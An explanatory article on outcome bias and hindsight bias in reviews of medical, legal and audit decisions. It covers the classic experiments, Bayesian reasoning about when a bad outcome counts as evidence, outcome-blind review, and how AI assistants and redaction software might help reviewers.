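# Can AI assistants reduce outcome bias and hindsight bias when people review decisions?

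## What outcome bias and hindsight bias are, and how large they are

Hospitals, courts, regulators and accident investigators regularly judge decisions that other people made weeks or years earlier. These reviewers usually know how things turned out, often because a bad result prompted the review. Psychologists have found that this knowledge distorts judgment in two ways. Hindsight bias is the tendency, after learning an outcome, to overestimate how likely or foreseeable it was beforehand. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge the quality of a decision by its result when the result adds no information about how well the decision-maker chose. Judging a decision by its result is not always biased, because a bad result is sometimes fair evidence of a bad decision.

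Reviewers can now also consult an AI assistant. It is usually a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict the next word, then trained further to follow instructions and answer questions. Its training text ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff. A model may therefore have no information about last month's inquest but still have the full story of a famous disaster ten years ago, including how it ended, even if the reviewer doesn't mention the ending. How much an assistant could help depends partly on how much bias there is to remove.

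### An invented case

Take an invented case. A 58-year-old man arrives at a hospital with chest pain. His first blood test is normal. An AI tool flags his heart tracing, but the doctor overrides the flag and sends him home. In 2% of such patients a heart attack follows, and this man has one two days later. (The tool that flagged the tracing belongs to the events under review. It is not the reviewer's assistant, which comes in only afterwards.)

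Decision time is the moment when the doctor sent the man home. The foresight probability is the chance of the outcome that a competent person could have given at that time, which here is 2%. Suppose a reviewer accepts the 2% but still marks the decision as poor, although he would have passed it had the man stayed well. He has outcome bias but not hindsight bias, because the heart attack changed his verdict but not his estimate of the probability. A second reviewer has never seen the 2% figure. After reading about the heart attack, she puts the chance at one in five and is convinced she would have said so on the day. But she thinks the normal blood test justified the discharge, and she would give the same mark whatever had happened next. She has hindsight bias but not outcome bias.

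Hindsight bias can also occur where there is no decision to judge, as when people feel after an election that the winner was always going to win. In most real reviews, though, the two biases probably act together. Reviewers overestimate how likely the heart attack was beforehand, which makes the doctor look reckless, and the heart attack also directly makes their judgment harsher. To measure one bias, an experimenter has to block the other.

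### Hindsight bias: Fischhoff's experiments and what followed

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original article, describes the 1975 experiments that made hindsight bias widely known. Israeli students read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. The events were the war of 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and two of a psychotherapist's cases. A "Before" group estimated the probability of four possible outcomes from the passage alone. Four "After" groups read the same passage with an extra sentence, which for each group presented a different one of the four outcomes as what had really happened. For three of these groups the sentence was false, which rules out the explanation that the passage simply pointed towards the true outcome.

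Students who were not told the outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Being told that the Gurkhas had won raised the average estimate for a Gurkha victory from 21.3% to 38.4%. Fischhoff ran 24 such comparisons, and the estimate for the reported outcome rose in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points and a range of 3.6 to 23.4. Reporting an outcome roughly doubled its estimated odds, and the effect was stronger for outcomes that had seemed less likely.

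The report also changed which facts looked important. According to one sentence in the Gurkha passage, the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated this sentence's relevance 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. The same could happen with the flag on the heart tracing in the invented case. It looks like the warning that mattered to a reviewer who knows about the heart attack, but it would look like another false alarm if the man had stayed well.

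As Fischhoff conceded, a higher estimate is not necessarily an error. Someone told that the Gurkhas won has perhaps learned something about mountain warfare, and nobody can calculate the true probability of a war that happened once. His two further experiments deal with this problem by changing the question. In Experiment 2, he told 80 students the outcome and asked them to answer as if they had not known it. If they could set the knowledge aside, their answers should have matched those of the Before group. Instead, their estimates were higher in 13 of 16 comparisons, by 9.2 points on average, which was not significantly less than the 10.8 points in the first experiment. In Experiment 3, another 94 students guessed how students who did not know the outcome had answered. Those who knew the outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who did not, whose guesses were close to the actual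 answers.

The instruction to disregard the outcome had almost no effect, and people were largely unaware of this. Fischhoff's preferred explanation is that people combine a result with everything else they know about an event as soon as they hear it, so they can no longer consult their earlier state of mind. He and a colleague found a similar effect in memory when they collected predictions about President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union and later asked the same people to recall their predictions. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened.

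Researchers usually express the size of hindsight bias as *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual answers. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 252 effect sizes from 95 studies and found a mean *d* of 0.39. At that size, a typical person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65% of the people who do not. An earlier pooling by Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, found a correlation of .17 between knowing the outcome and the estimate, and called it small. The two results are similar, since a correlation of .17 converts to a *d* of about 0.35 for groups of equal size (*d* = 2*r*/√(1 − *r*²)).

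Small average effects can still matter because a review often ends in a yes or a no, and a modest shift will change the answer in some cases. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham drew on 122 studies to estimate the share of people who would decide differently because of hindsight bias. Their estimates range from zero to somewhere between 7% and 27%, depending on how familiar people are with the task and the type of outcome they learn about. With that many studies, the variation is probably not an accident of a few samples.

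Recent attempts to repeat Fischhoff's own work have given mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021, with 890 participants and a *d* of 0.60 for Experiment 2. Pinto in 2024 and Seda and colleagues in 2025 both failed, and the 2025 team concluded that the original experiment has low replicability. Both failed attempts also examined depressive symptoms, which Fischhoff had not done. Two failures do not outweigh 95 pooled studies, but they are a reason to be cautious about the pooled average of 0.39. That average may also be somewhat too high, because 83 of the 95 studies were published and journals have long preferred positive findings. Most likely, the bias exists but is modest on average, and any single experiment, with its own passages and participants, can miss it.

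### Outcome bias: the surgery vignettes and what followed

A test for outcome bias has to keep hindsight bias out. Baron and Hershey (1988) did this in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* by telling readers the odds. They described a 55-year-old man with a heart condition whose chest pain had forced him to stop work. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician went ahead. In one version the operation succeeded, and in the other the man died. Readers knew everything the physician knew, including the 8% risk, so the outcome gave them no more evidence about the quality of the physician's thinking.

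Twenty undergraduates rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 after success and −0.05 after death. The outcome gap, which is the difference between ratings of the same decision after different outcomes, was therefore 0.90. Across all seven matched pairs of medical cases, the gap averaged 0.70. It was smaller but still present when the patient, rather than the physician, made the choice. These figures probably understate the effect, because each student rated both versions, and many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

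Baron and Hershey also tested gambles on a fair roulette wheel, because readers of a medical story might assume the case was more complicated than described and suspect the surgeon of missing something. In one gamble, a man chose between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. Participants rated his decision to gamble 7.5 on a scale from −30 to 30 when he won, and −6.5 when he lost. They also rated a safe choice higher when the rejected gamble would have lost.

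Outcomes affected people's ratings even when they thought outcomes should not matter. The experimenters asked the last eight students in the first experiment whether the outcome should count. Seven said it should not and one was unsure, yet the ratings of those seven still differed significantly between good and bad outcomes. Four of the eight were confident that they had ignored the outcome, but all four had taken it into account. A later experiment with 29 students excluded the ratings of anyone who thought outcomes ought to matter, and told everyone that the physician had no further information and did not perform the surgery. The gap shrank to 2.9 points on the 60-point scale.

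The first experiment had only twenty undergraduates, which is weak support for a general claim. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated it with 692 participants under a plan registered in advance, and the outcome again affected the ratings. Unlike in the original, the same person did not rate both versions.

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) has the largest sample: 2,058 Americans, each of whom saw one version of the bypass story. The mean rating was 1.66 after success and 0.88 after death, a gap of 0.78, or roughly 0.6 standard deviations. When the same people answered again some weeks later, the means were 1.64 and 1.04.

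Baron and Hershey used an operative risk of 8% in both versions, but Toubia and colleagues paired success with a risk of 8% and death with a risk of 2%. Their participants therefore gave the lower rating to the physician who had taken the smaller risk. Because the two groups judged different decisions, 0.78 is not strictly a measure of the outcome's effect. If the participants gave any weight to the risk, the ratings should have favoured the 2% operation, so the effect of the outcome alone must be larger than 0.78. These data don't show how much larger.

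Toubia and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, answer the same question in the role of each participant, based on that person's other survey answers. The simulated respondents all rated the operation favourably, and its outcome made no significant difference to their ratings. This does not show that language models are free of outcome bias, because the model was supposed to imitate people and did so badly on this question. Its answers may only reflect a general leniency towards medicine, since 4% of the simulated respondents refused a vaccine that carried its own risk of death, compared with about 45% of the participants. The bypass story is also a classic, so the model's training text could easily have included it along with the textbook answer.

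Baron and Hershey thought that in real life hindsight bias would also affect how people judge decisions, distorting those judgments more than either bias would alone. *Looking back on the London Olympics* (Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, 2015) used an internet survey about the 2012 Games to test how the two biases are connected. How successful people thought the Games had been, and how foreseeable they thought that success was, had separate effects on their judgment of the International Olympic Committee. One survey about one sporting event cannot settle the matter, but if the finding holds elsewhere, a reviewer who gets the probability right could still be swayed by the outcome. Like the first reviewer in the invented case, he could correctly put the probability at 2% and still judge the decision harshly.

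### Doctors as reviewers

Most of the participants so far were students or members of the public, and professionals might be better at judging work in their own field. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, tested 191 Dutch doctors, most of them emergency physicians and the rest mainly general practitioners. Each doctor read four short cases, taken from an earlier American study and chosen to range from excellent to poor care. For each case, the researchers randomly told the doctor of a good outcome, a bad outcome or no outcome. The doctors then rated the care and estimated how likely a bad outcome had been.

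| Case (quality of care by design) | Rated care adequate: after bad / no / good result | Estimated chance of a bad outcome: after bad / no / good result |
|---|---|---|
| Headache (excellent) | no significant difference | 8.0% / 6.6% / 7.4% |
| Abdominal pain (good) | 44% / 84% / 88% | 32.4% / 14.9% / 20.0% |
| Trauma (below average) | 9% / 31% / 43% | 43.5% / 32.1% / 31.5% |
| Chest pain (poor) | 5% / 8% / 24% | 62.2% / 49.2% / 38.2% |

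Knowing the result can make doctors judge care more harshly or more leniently than doctors who were not told it. In the abdominal pain case, a bad result cut the share of doctors who found the care adequate from 84% to 44%, while a good result hardly changed it. In the chest pain case, a good result raised that share from 8% to 24%. A committee that reviews only cases with bad results would miss the cases where a good result made the care look better.

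The headache case showed no effect. Plaum and colleagues suggest that its bad outcome was so rare that every doctor recognised it as rare, and that outcome bias may affect judgements of excellent care less. With only one such case, it is hard to tell which explanation is right, or whether the care was too good for anyone to mark down.

The study is weaker than the bypass experiments in one respect, because the doctors had to estimate the probability of a bad outcome themselves. A doctor who marked the care down may have done so because a bad outcome now looked more likely (hindsight bias), because of the result itself (outcome bias), or because a bad result reasonably made him suspect that the short description had left something out. The percentages in the table combine these effects, so the 44-point drop between a good and a bad result in the abdominal pain case does not measure outcome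 bias alone. This does not make the percentages less relevant to practice, because real reviews combine the same effects.

Neither age nor years of experience made a detectable difference to the ratings. The 191 participants were volunteers; the researchers had approached all 767 emergency physicians in the country and about 100 general practitioners. Only one participant had any experience with a medical disciplinary committee, so the figures describe practising doctors judging a colleague on paper, not professional case reviewers.

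## Deciding when a bad outcome counts as evidence

Some of the Dutch doctors' harshness after a bad result may have been fair suspicion rather than bias. To tell the two apart, a reviewer first has to decide what she is judging and for what purpose.

### What the reviewer is judging

A reviewer of the invented case could be judging the decision to discharge the man, given a normal blood test, a flag on the heart tracing and a 2% risk. She could also be judging how the doctor gathered his information, for example whether he examined the man properly or should have kept him for a second blood test. Or she could be judging the hospital, such as how often the tool raises false alarms or whether a doctor on a crowded night has a bed to offer. These judgments can differ, because a doctor may decide sensibly on information he should have improved, or work carefully in a department where mistakes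 are easy to make.

A reviewer who hasn't decided when a bad outcome counts as evidence is likely to end up complaining that the doctor should have found out more. Baron and Hershey point out that this complaint is equally true after a good result, but a bad result makes it more prominent. In one of their stories, a woman has a 5% chance of a cancer, and she and her physician agree to treat it at once only if the chance is 20% or more. An X-ray detects 80% of such cancers but gives a false alarm in 20% of healthy women. Even a positive X-ray would raise the chance to only about 17%, so it could not change the treatment, and a physician who skips it does nothing wrong.

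Forty-one students rated the decision to skip the X-ray −1.0 on a scale from −30 to 30 when the woman turned out to be healthy, and −9.3 when she had cancer. They rated the decision to order the pointless X-ray 16.8 and 11.2 in the same two cases. The effect of the outcome on ratings of the skipped test is uncertain, because 29 later students rated skipping it almost the same either way (−10.5 and −11.0). The preference for testing is well supported. A reviewer who wants to criticise a doctor for a missing test should therefore ask whether any result could have changed the decision, and an assistant can work this out if it has the test's error rates.

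### Reviews for learning and reviews for blame

*Coping with Hindsight Bias in the Field* (Gordon, 2014) distinguishes two harms of hindsight bias, which are that people judge others unfairly and that they learn the wrong lessons. Reviews meant for learning should therefore use the outcome differently from reviews meant to assign blame or liability.

In English hospitals, NHS England's *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework* (PSIRF) bars learning reviews from apportioning blame, deciding whether harm was preventable or identifying a cause of death. Coroners, the police, employers and professional regulators handle those questions in separate proceedings. A coroner must by law establish how a person died. The NHS Futures newsletter *PSIRF and coronial processes* describes coroners who now miss the clear chronologies and causes that older hospital reports gave them. It advises staff to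 gather evidence for learning reviews and inquests separately. The separation is imperfect in practice. England's health safety investigator, HSSIB, reports in *Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework* that coroners' expectations can influence which kind of learning review a hospital chooses.

When the goal is learning, the heart attack is one observation in a series. Gordon argues that outcomes are fairly strong evidence in fields with regular, repeated events, such as medicine, when someone studies many of them together, but that wars and political crises don't offer such a series. She therefore sees promise in adding near misses and similar cases that ended differently. People who want to learn must also be free to question the standard of care itself, while people judging a doctor can usually apply the standard that was in force when he made the decision.

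To hold someone accountable, the reviewer needs to know whether harm occurred and whether the decision caused it. The severity of the harm may also fairly affect the penalty. Baron and Hershey accept that it generally makes sense to punish people more for worse consequences, partly because it is usually hard to find out what they knew. But a heavier penalty does not mean that the person reasoned badly. A reviewer should tell the assistant which kind of review she is conducting, or it may judge whether the harm was preventable in a report that was meant to leave that question out.

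### When judging by outcomes is justified

Baron and Hershey distinguish three kinds of information. Actor information is what only the decision-maker knew at decision time. Judge information is what only the reviewer knows, typically the outcome. Joint information is what both knew. The outcome came too late to guide the choice, so it bears on the quality of the choice only indirectly, because it may help the reviewer guess at actor information. For example, someone who knows only that a space-shuttle flight ended in an accident can reasonably start from the hypothesis that somebody decided badly. The more joint information there is, the less the reviewer has to guess. Once the reviewer knows everything relevant that the decision-maker knew, any remaining effect of the outcome on her verdict is outcome bias.

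Outcomes can also improve later decisions of the same kind. Drawing a red card is evidence about a deck of unknown composition, but not about an ordinary deck. Baron and Hershey based an experiment on this difference, with 111 students from Baron's course on decision-making. Each student imagined a partner drawing cards for both of them, with a red card winning them $20 each. The partner drew once from an ordinary deck and once from a "mystery" deck, and the student then said whether the partner should choose for them again.

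A partner who lost on the mystery deck was sensible to switch to the ordinary one, because the losing black card was evidence against the mystery deck. A partner who switched after winning had ignored a reason to stay. Yet of the 29 students whose partner had won on the mystery deck, 13 became more willing to let the partner choose and one became less willing. Of the 29 whose partner had lost, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. The students reacted to the winnings, and only a few mentioned that the first card gave information about the deck.

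Outcomes are a poor direct measure of how well someone decides. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, a paper on measuring how consistently people and language models choose, Helzner (2026) accepts outcomes as such a measure only under strong assumptions, for instance that the decision-maker has proper incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities.

Hershey and Baron returned to the question in 1992 and criticised other researchers for failing to establish that judgement by outcomes is a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism rests on a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent". The ordinary fallacy is to conclude that a doctor was careless because careless doctors get bad results and this doctor got one. The probabilistic version is sound if bad results are more common after careless work and the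 reviewer concludes only that carelessness has become more likely, by an amount that can be calculated.

### The heart attack as evidence of carelessness

Suppose that 20% of discharges like the one in the invented case are careless, meaning that the doctor did not examine the patient properly. A heart attack follows 6% of careless discharges and 2% of careful ones, so the 2% risk in the original story is the risk after a proper examination. Of 1,000 discharges, 200 are careless, and 12 heart attacks follow them. The other 800 are careful, and 16 heart attacks follow them. A reviewer who knows only that the man had a heart attack is looking at one of these 28 cases, 12 of which were careless. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

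P(careless | heart attack) = (0.20 × 0.06) / (0.20 × 0.06 + 0.80 × 0.02) = 0.012 / 0.028 ≈ 43%

The heart attack more than doubles the estimated chance that the doctor was careless, although the doctor was still more likely careful than not. The size of the change depends on how much more often a heart attack follows careless work than careful work. Here it is three times as often, so the odds of carelessness triple, from 1:4 to 3:4. If it were twice as often, the chance would rise only to 33%, and if it were equally often, the chance would stay at 20%. A good result would have been much weaker evidence. If the man had stayed well, the chance of carelessness would have fallen only from 20% to about 19%.

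The 20% base rate has to come from all discharges, including those that ended well. A committee that sees only heart attacks will find carelessness in 43% of its cases. If it starts from that figure and then treats the next heart attack as fresh evidence, it will count the heart attack twice and arrive at 69%. An assistant that took its base rate from the committee's old reports would make the same mistake.

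A 43% chance that the discharge was careless would not be enough for a court. Gordon notes that a civil claimant usually has to show only that the evidence on their side is stronger, and 43% falls short even of that. The chance that carelessness caused the heart attack is lower still. About four of the 12 heart attacks after careless discharges would have happened after careful ones too, so carelessness accounts for only about eight of the 28, or 29%. A learning review could instead compare rates. If the hospital recorded 40 heart attacks per 1,000 discharges over a long period, rather than the expected 28, the same assumptions would imply that half of its discharges were careless.

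Now suppose the notes record what the doctor asked, what he found and why he overrode the flag, in enough detail to settle whether the examination was careful. If it was, this is one of the 16 heart attacks that followed careful discharges, and the chance that he was careless is zero. If he never examined the man, the chance is 100%. The heart attack changes neither figure, because it was evidence only about the examination, and the notes have already settled that. The reviewer may still think he was wrong to override the flag, but she has to argue that from the 2% risk and how much weight the flag deserved at the time.

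An experiment by Fisher and colleagues fits this reasoning. Evaluators appraised people who predicted bankruptcies, and the outcome affected the appraisals less when evaluators could observe how the person had reached the prediction.

### Why "ignore the result" is also wrong

Outcomes can be relevant even to a reviewer with no outcome bias. If she has no notes to go on, she should put the chance that the doctor was careless at 43% after a heart attack and 19% otherwise, and her ratings of the doctor may fairly differ too. An assistant that always tells her to ignore the result would keep her estimate at 20%, and she might close a file when she should have interviewed the doctor. For the same reason, a smaller outcome gap is clearly an improvement only when the raters already had all the relevant facts.

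Research on how people judge auditors shows that they can give outcomes too little weight as well as too much. Peecher and Piercey (2008), in *Judging audit quality in light of adverse outcomes*, asked people to judge whether an auditor had been negligent and compared their answers with those Bayes' rule implied, given each person's own prior beliefs. People judged too harshly when the Bayesian probability of negligence was fairly low and too leniently when it was fairly high. The researchers call the second error reverse outcome bias. They had predicted this pattern from prospect theory, an account of choice under risk in which people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones.

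Grenier, Peecher and Piercey (2007), in *Judging Auditor Negligence*, put the crossover at about 40%. They then tested remedies from earlier studies that reduce people's reliance on the outcome. Most of these reduced the excess harshness below 40% but worsened the excess leniency above it. Their own new remedy reduced both errors if people received it early in the process. None of this research tested an AI assistant, but a blanket instruction to disregard the outcome works in the same direction as the remedies that worsened leniency. The 43% in the invented case is too close to the crossover for these results to predict which way a reviewer would err.

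Mertins, Salbador and Long (2013) review this literature in *The outcome effect* and ask researchers to find out how evaluators can use the relevant information in an outcome without misusing it. This suggests that an assistant could ask three questions instead of applying a rule. What unknown fact about the decision could this result be evidence of? Does the file already settle that fact? How much more often does such a result follow bad practice than good? If nobody can even roughly answer the last question, the reviewer has no basis for saying how much the outcome should count.

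### The objection that records are never complete

Real hospital notes rarely settle a question completely. Doctors write them in a hurry, and one who fears an inquiry may record an examination he never made. Some information that only the doctor had will always be missing, so the heart attack will always be some evidence about his decision. Baron and Hershey partly agree. They think judging by outcomes is most useful when the evaluator has little other information, especially if decision-makers have a motive to deceive. But they also hold that a reviewer is still biased if she disbelieves, without a good reason, what she is told about the decision-maker's knowledge.

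The strength of the objection depends on how often careless doctors leave notes that look as thorough as those of careful doctors. Suppose careful doctors always write thorough notes, the reviewer has found thorough notes in the file, and the other figures stay the same.

| Careless doctors who also write thorough notes | Chance of carelessness, before counting the heart attack | After counting it |
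|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| One in ten | 2% | 7% |
| Half | 11% | 27% |
| All | 20% | 43% |

The heart attack counts fully as evidence against the doctor only if the notes are worthless. If the notes are usually honest, it justifies a small suspicion, far short of a finding against him. The reviewer should distrust the notes as much as she would have if the man had stayed well, because the last column already allows for the heart attack. If she trusts the notes less because of the heart attack and then also counts it against the doctor, she counts it twice, as the committee did.

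Missing information can't explain the whole effect of outcomes on judgement, because the effect also appeared in Baron and Hershey's roulette gambles, where people had all the relevant information. In a hospital, though, there is usually more to find out. A reviewer who doubts the notes can check them against records the doctor did not write, such as the tool's log or the time stamp on the blood test. A contradiction there could be much stronger evidence of carelessness than the heart attack.

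## Hiding the outcome from the first reviewer

Asking a reviewer to disregard the heart attack would achieve little, since Fischhoff's students could not set aside an outcome they already knew. It is more reliable to hide the result from her until she has judged the decision, which is called an outcome-blind review. Someone removes the outcome from the file, and the reviewer writes down her judgment. She then learns the result, and if she changes her judgment, she records the change and her reason for it.

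In the invented case, the reviewer would receive the doctor's notes, the normal blood test and the flagged heart tracing, but nothing written after the man went home. She might write that the examination was adequate, that the doctor had a defensible reason to override the flag, and that about 3% of such patients would have a heart attack. Then she learns that this man had one. If she now wants to call the discharge careless, she has to say which open question about the doctor's conduct the heart attack helps to answer. Without the written record, she might misremember her first opinion, as people misremembered their predictions about Nixon's trips.

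Hiding the outcome is simple when it appears in only one place. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners in the Netherlands scored trainees' diagnostic decisions in six short cases. Each case had two versions that differed only in the final sentence, which described a good or bad result. Scores averaged 6.26 out of 10 after good results and 5.25 after bad ones, where 5 or less meant insufficient. Deleting that sentence would have removed the gap. Real files are harder to clean because traces of the outcome can appear anywhere in them.

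### Blinding in radiology

Much of the research on hiding outcomes from reviewers concerns radiology, because a scan stays exactly as the original radiologist saw it. Robinson and Mehta (2021), in *Bias in Radiology Litigation*, consider blinding impractical in most other medical settings. They run a company that provides blinded reviews of scans for lawsuits, so they have a financial interest in the subject.

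Radiologists who know the result search an image differently. Littlefair, Brennan and Mello-Thoms (2016), in *Outcomes Knowledge May Bias Radiological Decision-making*, had 12 radiologists read the same 40 chest images twice, two weeks apart, without telling them that the images were the same. The first time, the radiologists heard only that the patients had a cough. The second time, they heard that every patient had a lung tumour six months later, and in which lobe. With this information, they found more of the real nodules. They also raised more false alarms in the named lobe and fewer elsewhere, while their accuracy in sorting whole cases into normal and abnormal stayed the same. Practice may explain part of the better detection, because everyone did the uninformed reading first, but it would not explain the extra false alarms in the named lobe.

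Prior knowledge can even help radiologists see things in an image that they would otherwise miss. Schill, Gray and Brady (2023), in *Visual hindsight bias for abnormal mammograms in radiologists*, showed 34 radiologists breast scans for three seconds each and asked whether the abnormality was a mass or a calcium deposit. Each scan appeared in five versions, from clear to heavily degraded, mixed with other scans. On the most degraded version, the radiologists scored 0.60 if they had already seen the clear one and 0.55 if they had not, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The difference is small, and both scores are close to guessing. But an expert witness who knows what the tumour looks like will probably find it easier to see on the old scan than the original radiologist did.

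One experiment suggests that a warning may be enough to reduce hindsight bias. In *The effect of visual hindsight bias on radiologist perception*, Chen, Littlefair and colleagues (2020) asked 16 radiologists to sharpen a blurred chest image until they could see a nodule, and then to blur it again until the nodule disappeared. The two points differed, and the difference was larger for faint nodules. After the researchers explained hindsight bias and asked the radiologists to counteract it, the difference was no longer significant. However, all the radiologists received the warning before their second attempt, so the improvement may have come from practice. It is also easier to deliberately correct a blur setting than an opinion about a colleague.

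The most direct test of blinding used a real lawsuit. Four radiologists testifying for the plaintiff had found three abnormalities on a trauma patient's CT scan that the original radiologist had not reported. Semelka, Ryan and colleagues (2010), in *Objective Determination of Standard of Care*, placed this scan among five others, chosen to resemble an ordinary emergency caseload, and sent all six to 31 radiologists who knew nothing of the lawsuit. None reported the fracture of the third thoracic vertebra or the slight widening of two joints lower in the spine. Nineteen reported the fracture of the tenth thoracic vertebra. Carelessness alone does not explain the misses, because 30 of the 31 found everything on the other trauma scan, according to HealthDay's *Blinded Radiologists, Expert Witnesses Differ in Conclusions*.

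The result shows how hard the abnormalities were to find without knowing that something had gone wrong. A court needs to know this when it judges the original radiologist. Twelve of the 31 radiologists missed even the most visible of the three abnormalities. A court might still call that miss negligent, but it would know how common the miss was. This was only one scan from one lawsuit, and the result does not show that the witnesses were wrong about what was on it.

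### Software that masks race in prosecutors' files

Semelka and colleagues had to hide only one scan among five others. Hiding information in thousands of written files takes software. California uses such software, although it hides race rather than outcomes. Under a law passed in 2022, prosecutors first read a police report with race-related details masked and decide whether to charge the person. They then read the full report and must document any change to their decision (*Justice without Sight*, University of Miami Race and Social Justice Law Review).

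Half of California's 58 counties told researchers that they do the masking with bc2, an open-source program that handled at least 119,030 cases in 2025. The program converts a report to plain text, and a language model picks out the narrative and replaces names, physical descriptions and places with neutral labels. A final check compares the result with the original and rejects it if more than a tenth of the characters have changed, not counting the labels. That tolerance would be too loose for medical notes, where losing the word "no" can reverse a finding. An assistant that hides outcomes could instead be limited to deleting text, so that an ordinary comparison program could confirm that every remaining word appears in the original.

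The program's developers evaluated it themselves. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) ran it on 1,067 police reports. A stronger language model searched the masked text for anything the program had missed, and the researchers corrected its findings using a sample that people had checked. After masking, 3.3% of the narratives still contained at least one item that the law requires prosecutors to hide, down from 98.2%. The test is strict, because one missed name in a 10,000-word report counts as a failure.

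Testing also improved the program. When places are counted along with the items named in the law, an earlier version missed something in 30.0% of narratives and the current one in 6.7%. The earlier version had missed abbreviations such as "W/F" for a white woman. The researchers acknowledge that 6.7% may be too low, because they calculated it from the same reports in which they had found these errors.

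Even perfect masking would not hide race completely. Walia and colleagues had a language model rate clues such as clothing, neighbourhood or manner of speech in 1,445 reports, then used the ratings to predict whether the arrested person was white. They measured how often the prediction ranked a report about a non-white person above one about a white person from the same county. Guessing would score 0.5.

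| Information available | Score |
|---|---|
| The full report | 0.821 |
| What remains under the state's rules | 0.702 |
| What remains after bc2, which also hides places and more physical details | 0.627 |
| Only basic facts, such as the alleged offence and the county's population | 0.529 |

The middle two scores were calculated as if the masking worked perfectly, so real files probably reveal somewhat more. *Blind charging*, from the developers' research group, the Computational Policy Lab, had described the group's redaction as close to the theoretical limit. In this test, though, 0.627 is some way above the 0.529 that a prosecutor could reach with basic facts alone.

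None of these figures show that masking makes charging decisions fairer. The developers have finished a randomised trial to test this but had not published the results when their evaluation appeared in September 2026. The trial was designed for up to a dozen prosecutors' offices in Missouri, Washington and California, according to Arnold Ventures' *Could AI Help Make Prosecutors' Decisions Race-Blind*.

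### Taking an outcome out of a file

An outcome is easier to hide than race in one respect. Clues to race appear throughout a report, but an outcome comes after the decision, so ending the file at the time of the decision removes most traces of it. The assistant has to sort entries by when someone wrote them, not by the day they describe. Suppose, in the invented case, a nurse heard about the heart attack and then added a note, filed under the day of the discharge, that the man had looked grey as he left. An assistant that sorted by the day of the event would keep her note.

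Dates can also reveal the outcome. If the notes stop at the discharge and ten blacked-out pages begin two days later, the reviewer can guess what happened. The assistant should remove the later pages instead of masking them, renumber the rest, and replace calendar dates with hours since arrival.

The content and tone of later documents are harder to deal with. *Impact of neuroradiologist second opinion on staging and management* compared original reports on cancer scans with specialists' second opinions. The study could not hide from its reviewers which reports were second opinions, because those reports discussed the original findings and included clinical information that might have emerged only later. Removing these passages would have changed the reports substantially. A hospital has the same problem with the statement the doctor writes after hearing about the heart attack. It may contain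 the only account of why he overrode the flag, but he will have written it to defend himself. It is better to leave this statement out of the first step and give it to the reviewer with the result than to have an assistant rewrite it in a neutral tone.

A hospital could check its redaction as Walia and colleagues checked theirs, by giving a language model redacted files and asking it to guess which cases ended badly. Some guesses can be correct even if the redaction works, because sicker patients do worse. The hospital should therefore compare the model's accuracy with that of guesses based only on basic facts such as age and test results. If the model does much better with the redacted notes, someone should look for the passages that helped it.

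### Mixing in files that ended well

Redaction can't hide that someone asked for a review. As Robinson and Mehta point out, an expert who hears from a lawyer already knows the outcome was bad. To get around this, Semelka and colleagues' study sent the disputed scan with others. Robinson and Mehta describe two ways to do this in lawsuits, which they say lawyers have used in more than 130 cases. The expert either interprets every scan in a small set, or reads each scan with the original report and says whether that report was good enough. The expert knows that at least one scan is in dispute but not which.

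They also describe a more complete deception, in which the disputed scan appears in the expert's daily work as if it came from a new patient. This requires false patient records, which hospital security rules generally forbid, and an accomplice to answer the phone if the expert has questions.

In the invented case, a reviewer who guesses the heart attack from the request for a review could start from a 43% chance of carelessness before opening the file. If she knows that the man's file is mixed with those of nine patients who stayed well, she would start from 22% for each file, close to the ordinary 20%. With only one other file, she would start from 31%. When she later learns which patient had the heart attack, she will count it as evidence only once.

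The reviewer should know roughly how many of the files ended badly. Walia and colleagues warn that prosecutors who cannot see race may assume that everyone belongs to the disadvantaged group and treat everyone equally harshly. Similarly, a reviewer who suspects that every file ended in a death could mark them all too low.

Mixed batches also include poor decisions that happened to end well, such as the poor chest pain care that some Dutch doctors found adequate after a good result. *Cognitive biases in shoulder surgery decision-making* recommends that surgeons discuss good results as well as complications and ask whether they were right for the right reasons. The main drawback is the extra time for the reviewer, who reads ten files instead of one. An assistant can find and redact comparable discharges, which reduces preparation time but not reading time. A hospital could reserve the procedure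 for cases where a verdict has serious consequences.

### Changing the verdict after learning the result

The American College of Radiology's *Practice Parameter on the Physician Expert Witness in Radiology and Radiation Oncology* tells expert witnesses never to use later findings in an opinion on the standard of care, the level of care a competent doctor would have provided. By this rule, the verdict on the original radiologist should not change after the outcome is revealed. The rule suits radiology because the scan holds most of the information that radiologist had, so the outcome adds little. Hospital notes leave more uncertainty about what the doctor knew, so a reviewer can fairly give the heart attack some weight.

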